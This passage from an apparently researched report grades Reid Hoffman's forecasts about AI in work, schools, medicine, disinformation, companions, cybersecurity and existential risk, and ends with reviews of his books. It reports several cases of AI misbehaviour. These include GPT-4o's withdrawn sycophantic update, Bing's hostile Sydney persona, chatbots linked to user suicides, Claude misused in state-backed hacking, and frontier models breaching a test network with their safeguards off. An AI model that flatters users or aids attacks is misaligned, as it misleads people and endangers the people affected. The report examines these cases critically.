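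METR's follow-up, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), suggests the slowdown did not last. Developers returning from the first trial needed about 18 percent less time with AI, though the margin of error ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits needed about 4 percent less, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because some developers had refused to join so as not to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason.

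Hoffman's "massively", taken literally as a claim about GPT-4 and its contemporaries, was right for writing a press release but wrong for experienced programmers working on their own projects. Newer tools have probably brought the result for programmers closer to his forecast. The forecast is still undecided because the evidence conflicts about how large the gain is across real jobs.

### Schools

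In *Impromptu*, Hoffman sides with two teachers who started using ChatGPT in their lessons within months of its release. Steven Mintz, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, required his students to write essays with it and hand in a log of the changes they made to its text. Cherie Shields, a high school English teacher, used it to comment on drafts. She needed about a week to return a batch of eighty essays, whereas ChatGPT could respond at once.

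Hoffman asks whether language models can help teachers get materially better results for tens of millions of pupils. He answers that Mintz and Shields think so, and that he "would not bet against their enthusiastic example", which is the closest the chapter comes to a forecast. He also acknowledges that several education technology companies have paid for randomised trials and learned that their products made no difference.

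Hoffman's opposition to New York City's school ban on ChatGPT was advice, so this report doesn't judge it as a forecast, but city policy did match it for a while. The city had blocked ChatGPT in January 2023. That May, two months after *Impromptu* came out, schools chancellor David Banks dropped the policy and wrote in the education news outlet Chalkbeat that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do.

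The mood changed again in September 2026, when New York announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, 2026). The Los Angeles moratorium would apply to a high school class like Shields's, but New York's ban would not.

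Hoffman compares ChatGPT to the pocket calculator, which alarmed parents in the mid-1970s but had the backing of the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics by 1980. The two largest US school districts have so far not followed that pattern. A chatbot also differs from a calculator in that it can do a whole assignment rather than only part of a maths problem.

A Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52, about 3 percent, that could test cause and effect, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026). Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

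*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the best trials, with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. During maths practice, one group used a plain chatbot running on GPT-4, another used a tutor version that gave hints written with teachers' help and held back the answers, and a third had only their books and notes. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and the tutor by 127 percent. In a later exam without AI, students who had practised with the plain chatbot did 17 percent worse than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor did about the same as the group without AI.

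Hoffman's larger hope was for Africa, where he imagined language models improving the scripted lessons that some schools already deliver by tablet. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) tested a related idea in Nigeria. Secondary students used a GPT-4 chatbot with a teacher's guidance in six weeks of after-school sessions. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than students outside the programme, enough to lift an average student to about the 62nd percentile. The effect is large, and the set-up is much like the one Hoffman recommends. But the comparison group had no extra lessons, so part of the gain may have come from the additional hours with a teacher.

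It is still unclear whether language models can improve schooling on the scale Hoffman has in mind. The good results come from tools that teachers built or supervised, which supports his view of AI as a copilot. Students who use an ordinary chatbot without supervision may learn less.

### Patients and cures

*Superagency* describes a future in which AI helps patients and speeds up the search for cures. Hoffman went further in January 2026, when he told Every that people with a serious medical question, and their doctors, are making a mistake if they don't get a second opinion from a leading AI model.

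The models do well on medical cases by themselves, but people using them often do not. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than people who used their usual methods at home. Many left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the reply. The cases were invented and the models are now old, but even a better model can't fully compensate when patients leave out symptoms.

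Doctors had a similar problem in a smaller trial. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians difficult cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. This fits poorly with Hoffman's argument that a model becomes more powerful when a person works with it, because here involving doctors apparently lowered GPT-4's score.

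A more encouraging study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), followed 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI assistant that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Those clinicians made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. OpenAI helped run the study, which did not show that patients recovered better. Still, it suggests that the assistant works best when it gives warnings without being asked and leaves the decision to the clinician. It is still unclear whether the forecast that AI will help patients is right.

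Hoffman's hopes for faster cures are harder to grade because he gives no baseline for "faster". He has also said he hopes researchers will have found promising target molecules for all the major diseases in a decade. That forecast has a deadline in the mid-2030s, so it is still undecided, and people will be able to dispute which molecules are promising.

AI drug development has produced at least one promising result. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu and colleagues (2025) report a 12-week trial, with 71 patients, of a drug that Insilico Medicine found and designed with AI for a fatal lung disease. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients, so the result justifies a larger trial but does not establish a cure.

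Manas AI started with $24.6 million and plans to work on prostate cancer, lymphoma and an aggressive form of breast cancer. New drugs usually take years to reach human trials and several more to complete them. A company less than two years old could not have taken a new drug through that process by December 2026, however good its AI is.

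## Forecasts about risk, and how reviewers received both books

### Missteps and course corrections

Hoffman accepts in both books that AI will do harm, but he claims that people can correct most of that harm as they go, and will do so better by using the technology than by holding it back. On page 22 of *Impromptu*, he predicts more embarrassing stories like that of Sydney, the hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in February 2023. He also expects other missteps and "important course corrections".

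Hoffman argues in the conclusion that every useful technology has brought losses, and that people have responded with rules. More than 400 Americans over fifteen injure themselves in baths and showers every day, so building codes regulate bathrooms. He writes that zero risk and zero regulation are both possible only with zero progress. Texting drivers cause nearly 400,000 injuries a year in the United States, yet Americans have not made the laws against texting while driving as strict as they could, because they find smartphones so useful. He asks readers to accept some losses from AI too, and hopes lawmakers will avoid a "legislate-fast-and-break-things mindset".

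The smartphone comparison leaves out who bears the loss. A driver who uses his phone at the wheel gets the benefit, but a cyclist he hits never agreed to the risk.

On page 210 Hoffman lists tragedies that other people foresee, including a depressed person who dies by suicide after consulting a language model. He doesn't dispute them, and says plainly that bad things are coming. Later that month the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the death of a man who had spent weeks confiding in a chatbot. Hoffman hardly mentions extinction in the conclusion. The future he himself dreads most is a comfortable one, thirty to a hundred years away, in which people let AI choose their homes and decide when they have children.

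Some early missteps did bring quick corrections. Microsoft limited the length of Bing conversations within days of Sydney's outbursts. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of releasing it because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. But OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some of its testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, and that it had released the update anyway because users in trials liked it. The company could have caught the fault before release. Hoffman's forecast of missteps and corrections held up, but it was an easy one, since he didn't say which harms people would correct or how fast.

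### Disinformation

Hoffman puts mass-produced disinformation at the top of his list of ways language models could damage journalism. To show how easy it is to produce, he prints a fake news story about Vladimir Putin that GPT-4 wrote in seconds. He thinks bad actors will inevitably use the tools this way, but he rejects bans as "unilateral disarmament". He wants AI to detect false material, but thinks it may be more important for news organisations to "flood the zone with truth". For example, every article could include a button that runs an outside auditor's AI to check the article's statistics, sources and images. He concedes that many people want fake news because it supports what they already believe.

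In December 2023 he made a more specific forecast. *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to 'fumble the future'* (Sternlicht, 2023) quotes him predicting that "the Russians and other folks" would interfere in the 2024 American election. The forecast held up. Days before the vote, US intelligence agencies and the FBI said Russian influence actors were behind a fake video of Haitian immigrants claiming to vote illegally in Georgia. It was a safe prediction, because Russia had also interfered in 2016 and 2020.

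AI seems to have mattered less in the 2024 elections than many people feared. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that half of the cases involved no intent to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Chatbots that argue with voters may be a bigger danger than fake videos. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

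Hoffman's remedy has some experimental support. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But these people had agreed to take part, and a button on a newspaper's website can't help people who never visit the site. Hoffman says only that such efforts could "potentially" dent the market for misinformation, which is too vague to grade.

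He also predicts on page 103 that social media users and platforms will start to develop new ways of proving that people are human. This soon happened. LinkedIn introduced free identity verification in April 2023, and Worldcoin, a company Sam Altman co-founded, launched that July with a device that scans people's irises.

### Innovation as a form of safety

By the end of 2023 Hoffman was warning mainly against too much caution. At the conference that Sternlicht covered, he said the important thing was "to not fumble the future". He said people would have no cars if they had considered only crashes and injuries.

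In the *Superagency* chapter "Innovation is Safety", Hoffman and Beato argue for iterative deployment because nobody can foresee all of a new technology's faults. They add that competition encourages responsible development, because companies with poor safety records lose credibility and customers. They also argue that heavy regulation would move development to countries and organisations that care less about safety, and would favour large companies that can afford to comply.

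Hoffman still accepts some rules. He said in Marketplace's *“Superagency” explores how AI can enhance human potential to new heights* (2025) that governments should try to prevent the most catastrophic errors, such as helping terrorists or rogue states, and otherwise rely on dialogue and monitoring. He told Conversations with Tyler in 2023 that developers should be responsible for meeting a defined set of safety tests, though not for everything a user might do. He also praised President Biden's 2023 order that large developers share their safety test results with the government and hoped it would survive, but Donald Trump repealed it on his first day back in office.

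Hoffman's position on regulation is unclear, however. In *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience* (Liedtke, 2025), an interview published the day before Marketplace's, he agreed with Trump's supporters that it was time to loosen Biden's regulation of technology. He may have had other rules in mind, but he didn't say which.

The history of cars supports only part of his argument. *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026) points out that the United States did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968 or airbags in all new cars until 1998, although engineers had shown in the 1950s that airbags could work. Carmakers called each requirement premature, and deaths fell substantially after the rules changed. The R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* accepts that seat belts and bumpers helped but argues that driverless cars can do far more,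 since they don't get drunk or distracted.

Both accounts can be right. American road deaths per mile have fallen by more than three-quarters since 1966, thanks to better cars, roads and medicine as well as rules. But the improvement took decades, and much of it required laws that manufacturers opposed. If the car analogy holds, AI companies will resist such laws too.

### AI companions

When Liedtke asked whether people might become isolated by befriending AI, Hoffman answered that "some of that will happen for sure", but he thought good design would limit it. He said that when a user calls Inflection's chatbot Pi a best friend, Pi replies that it is an AI companion and asks about the user's human friends. He also hoped talking to something "infinitely patient" could help people become better versions of themselves.

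Research so far is mixed, so it doesn't settle whether Hoffman's hope was justified. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas and colleagues, found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, at least in the short term. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, by Fang and colleagues (2025), followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and socialised less, though lonely people may use chatbots more. Hoffman also admitted that some people would isolate themselves, which is probably right but was very easy to predict.

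Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, shows what can happen when a chatbot is designed less carefully. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, and other families later sued too. In November 2025, almost 21 months after the boy's death, the company barred users under 18 from open-ended chats.

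Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Forty-two attorneys general then objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer bid more than $32 million for the platform. The company said when announcing the auction that the service will continue and that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

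The product changed in large part because of lawsuits, regulators' questions and press reports, after children had died. Hoffman and Beato could still see the bankruptcy as an example of an unsafe company losing out. Public use did expose the danger, but through the harm that safety measures should have prevented.

### Cyberattacks and models nobody can recall

Iterative deployment works best when the developer keeps control of the model. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state were using Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and it closed their accounts. A few of the attacks had already succeeded, but Anthropic could detect the misuse and stop it.

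Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, and its developer can't correct those copies by updating the original. Hoffman raised this problem in January 2025, when he told Goldman that his main concern about models such as DeepSeek's was whether rogue states, terrorists or criminals could easily retrain them. He said there was no test data yet. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Reid Hoffman predicts a ‘cyber hurricane’ next year*, reported on 7 December that Hoffman thought he had seen an example of such misuse. In October hackers had heated supermarket refrigerators across France. Hoffman said, without inside information, that Iran seemed to be responsible and had probably used open models stripped of their safety limits. France blames a unit tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran denies it.

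The strongest models have meanwhile become much better at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The test had no active defenders, the safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access. Even so, the result came only months after a model first beat the institute's small, weakly defended network, in April.

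Hoffman now expects a "cyber hurricane" in 2027. The forecast is still unresolved, and he did not say what would count as a hurricane, though a quiet year would clearly count against him. He also put the chance that people will need to "rewrite the internet" at "above 0%", which is too vague to grade.

His answer is to direct more AI computing power to defence. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a serious weakness in HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), and nobody had yet deployed it. Equipment already in use is harder to protect. Hoffman himself says encryption built into chips is slow to fix, so defenders may know about a flaw long before they can remove it.

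### From "very remote" to "genuine" existential risk

In the Marketplace interview, Hoffman called killer robots a "very remote possibility". He was more worried about pandemics, and said AI was the only way he could think of to detect a very dangerous one and develop vaccines in time. By that reasoning, slowing AI to avoid one existential risk would increase another. This is a reasonable point about trade-offs, but AI can also increase pandemic risk. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons.

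Liedtke asked Hoffman about Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize winner who considers AI a threat to humanity. Hoffman said he compares risks with the risk of driving to the airport, and doesn't worry much about those of a similar size. He said a larger, existential risk would be a reason to put more energy into steering AI.

Car crashes kill roughly 12 in every 100,000 Americans a year, or about 0.12 percent over a decade. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent. That is a personal estimate and could be far too high, but it is more than eighty times the risk of dying in a car crash. Unlike extinction, road deaths also leave a society that can learn from them.

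Hoffman (2026) took a more serious tone that September in *AI for All Americans*. He wrote that AI poses "genuine existential risk" and that this risk is complicated. He applauded a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow advances in the most powerful models, place independent evaluators inside laboratories and coordinate government safety requirements. He also welcomed the agreement of OpenAI's Sam Altman on pacing and evaluators. Both companies have since acted on the evaluator proposal. Anthropic gave staff of the evaluator METR employee-like access in October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November.

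Hoffman thought the proposals lacked a plan for sharing the benefits. He called for a "dual mandate" of prosperity for the many and American leadership in AI, with public safety as a condition of both. For example, he wanted local governments to bargain in public with data centres for benefits to residents. He criticised accelerationists who accept disruption on others' behalf but won't pay for it. He rejected a moratorium because he thought it would hand power to bad actors and hostile countries such as China.

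Hoffman's clearest change is that he now supports pacing. In *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, an excerpt from *Superagency*, he had dismissed "prohibitions, pauses, and other efforts to micro-manage" as no help with AI's challenges. He still objects to a general halt. Calling the risk "genuine" doesn't contradict calling it "very remote", since a small risk can be real, and he has given no probability.

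In December he argued that slowing down does not help people predict the future. This is hard to reconcile with his applause for pacing three months earlier. He could support limits on only the most powerful models, but his December argument would count against those limits too. The argument also omits another reason to slow down, which is to give people time to fix weaknesses they already know about. *Radical Optionality* describes the wider dilemma that precaution is attractive where harm may be irreversible, but strict rules could drive development to places with less oversight. Hoffman takes the risk of driving development elsewhere seriously, but has said much less about how iterative deployment would deal with irreversible harm.

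### Reviews of "Impromptu"

Vivek Kumar Singh reviewed *Impromptu* for the *Journal of Information Technology Case & Application Research* in December 2024. He thought it offered useful insights for business scholars and practitioners, but that its coverage of other aspects of generative AI and of prompt engineering (writing instructions for a model) might be limited. The limited coverage of other aspects of generative AI has become a more serious problem as rivals have taken market share from ChatGPT. Hoffman had at least warned readers that the book was a snapshot.

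In *Gwangju News*, an English-language magazine in South Korea, Michael Attard described Hoffman as an "unabashed believer" in AI's power to improve the world and produce more enlightened people. That fits most of the book, but less so its final pages, which raise the worry that people will become comfortably dependent on AI. The school trial in Turkey gives some support to that worry, since students who had practised with a plain chatbot did worse without it.

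Hoffman himself raises another objection on page 95, where he admits that a reader could take GPT-4's remarks about the need for human journalists as "blandly collegial brushoffs" from a flattering machine. He calls this the cynical view and says he sees much truth in the remarks. The cynical view has become more plausible since OpenAI had to withdraw an update to a later model because it was too flattering. GPT-4's remarks may still be true, but its agreement with Hoffman is weak evidence for them.

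### Reviews of "Superagency"

The Kirkus Reviews reviewer called "Superagency" "largely sophomoric" and said that Hoffman and Beato oversimplify, rely on false dichotomies and fail to prove their case. The book compares regulating language models to laws against robbery, which reduce muggings without ending them, and the reviewer thought the two fields were too different to compare. The events of 2026 support that criticism, because nobody can recall an open-weight model the way police can arrest a robber. The reviewer also thought the book sometimes read as if AI had written it. Beato acknowledges "endless conversations" with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini while drafting, but that doesn't show whether AI wrote any of the text.

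Hoffman has replied to the criticism that he simplifies history. He told Marketplace that he had asked AI agents to criticise his draft as a historian of technology would, and that they mostly found him too simplistic about the steam engine. He answered that a historian would need 400 or 800 pages for what he covers in four. Limited space excuses the lack of detail but not his choice of examples, since a paragraph would be enough to cover the decades carmakers spent resisting safety rules, which bear directly on his argument.

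Jorge Arango, who writes about information architecture, was much more favourable. He called Hoffman and Beato's approach "refreshingly pragmatic" and agreed that experience should inform regulation. He read them as supporting cautious rules, whereas Kirkus thought they were trying to persuade readers that regulation is undemocratic. Hoffman's interviews fit Arango's reading better. Arango also highlighted their proposal to use benchmarks, or standard tests, before writing new laws. That idea has aged fairly well, since the UK institute's tests gave early warning of what the new models can do, though somebody still has to decide what happens when a model gets a worrying result.

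*Reading Hoffman’s Superagency*, in the trade publication People Matters, praises the book's clarity and conviction but considers it more a manifesto than a manual, with the hardest questions left unanswered. Shortform's summary of the book addresses one of those questions, the concentration of power, and notes that a few companies came to dominate social media with very little regulation. This counts against the claim that light rules keep a market open. What happened to Inflection and Adept also supports the objection, since no regulator drove them towards the largest companies. Hoffman partly answers it in his 2026 essay, where he now wants companies and governments to negotiate over who benefits.

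A Goodreads reader objected that the book's account of market-led progress was selective, and connected this to Hoffman's investments and his seat on Microsoft's board. In the introduction, Hoffman had already responded to concerns about his financial interests. His later support for pacing AI development is some evidence that he isn't simply acting out of self-interest, because it could delay products from companies he has invested in. The evidence isn't conclusive, since an agreed slowdown could also protect those companies from competitors.

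The praise on the jacket and in the publicity differs from the reviews as evidence because some of it comes from people with ties to Hoffman. Satya Nadella, who endorsed the book, runs Microsoft, where Hoffman was a director, and Bill Gates co-founded the company. Fei-Fei Li helped found Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, to which Hoffman donates. The venture capitalist Brad Feld called the book "spectacular" in a blog post, *Reid Hoffman's Superagency*. The publisher quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari calling it "fascinating and insightful". In the longer version of his endorsement, Harari adds that he disagrees with some of its main arguments but hopes they are right.
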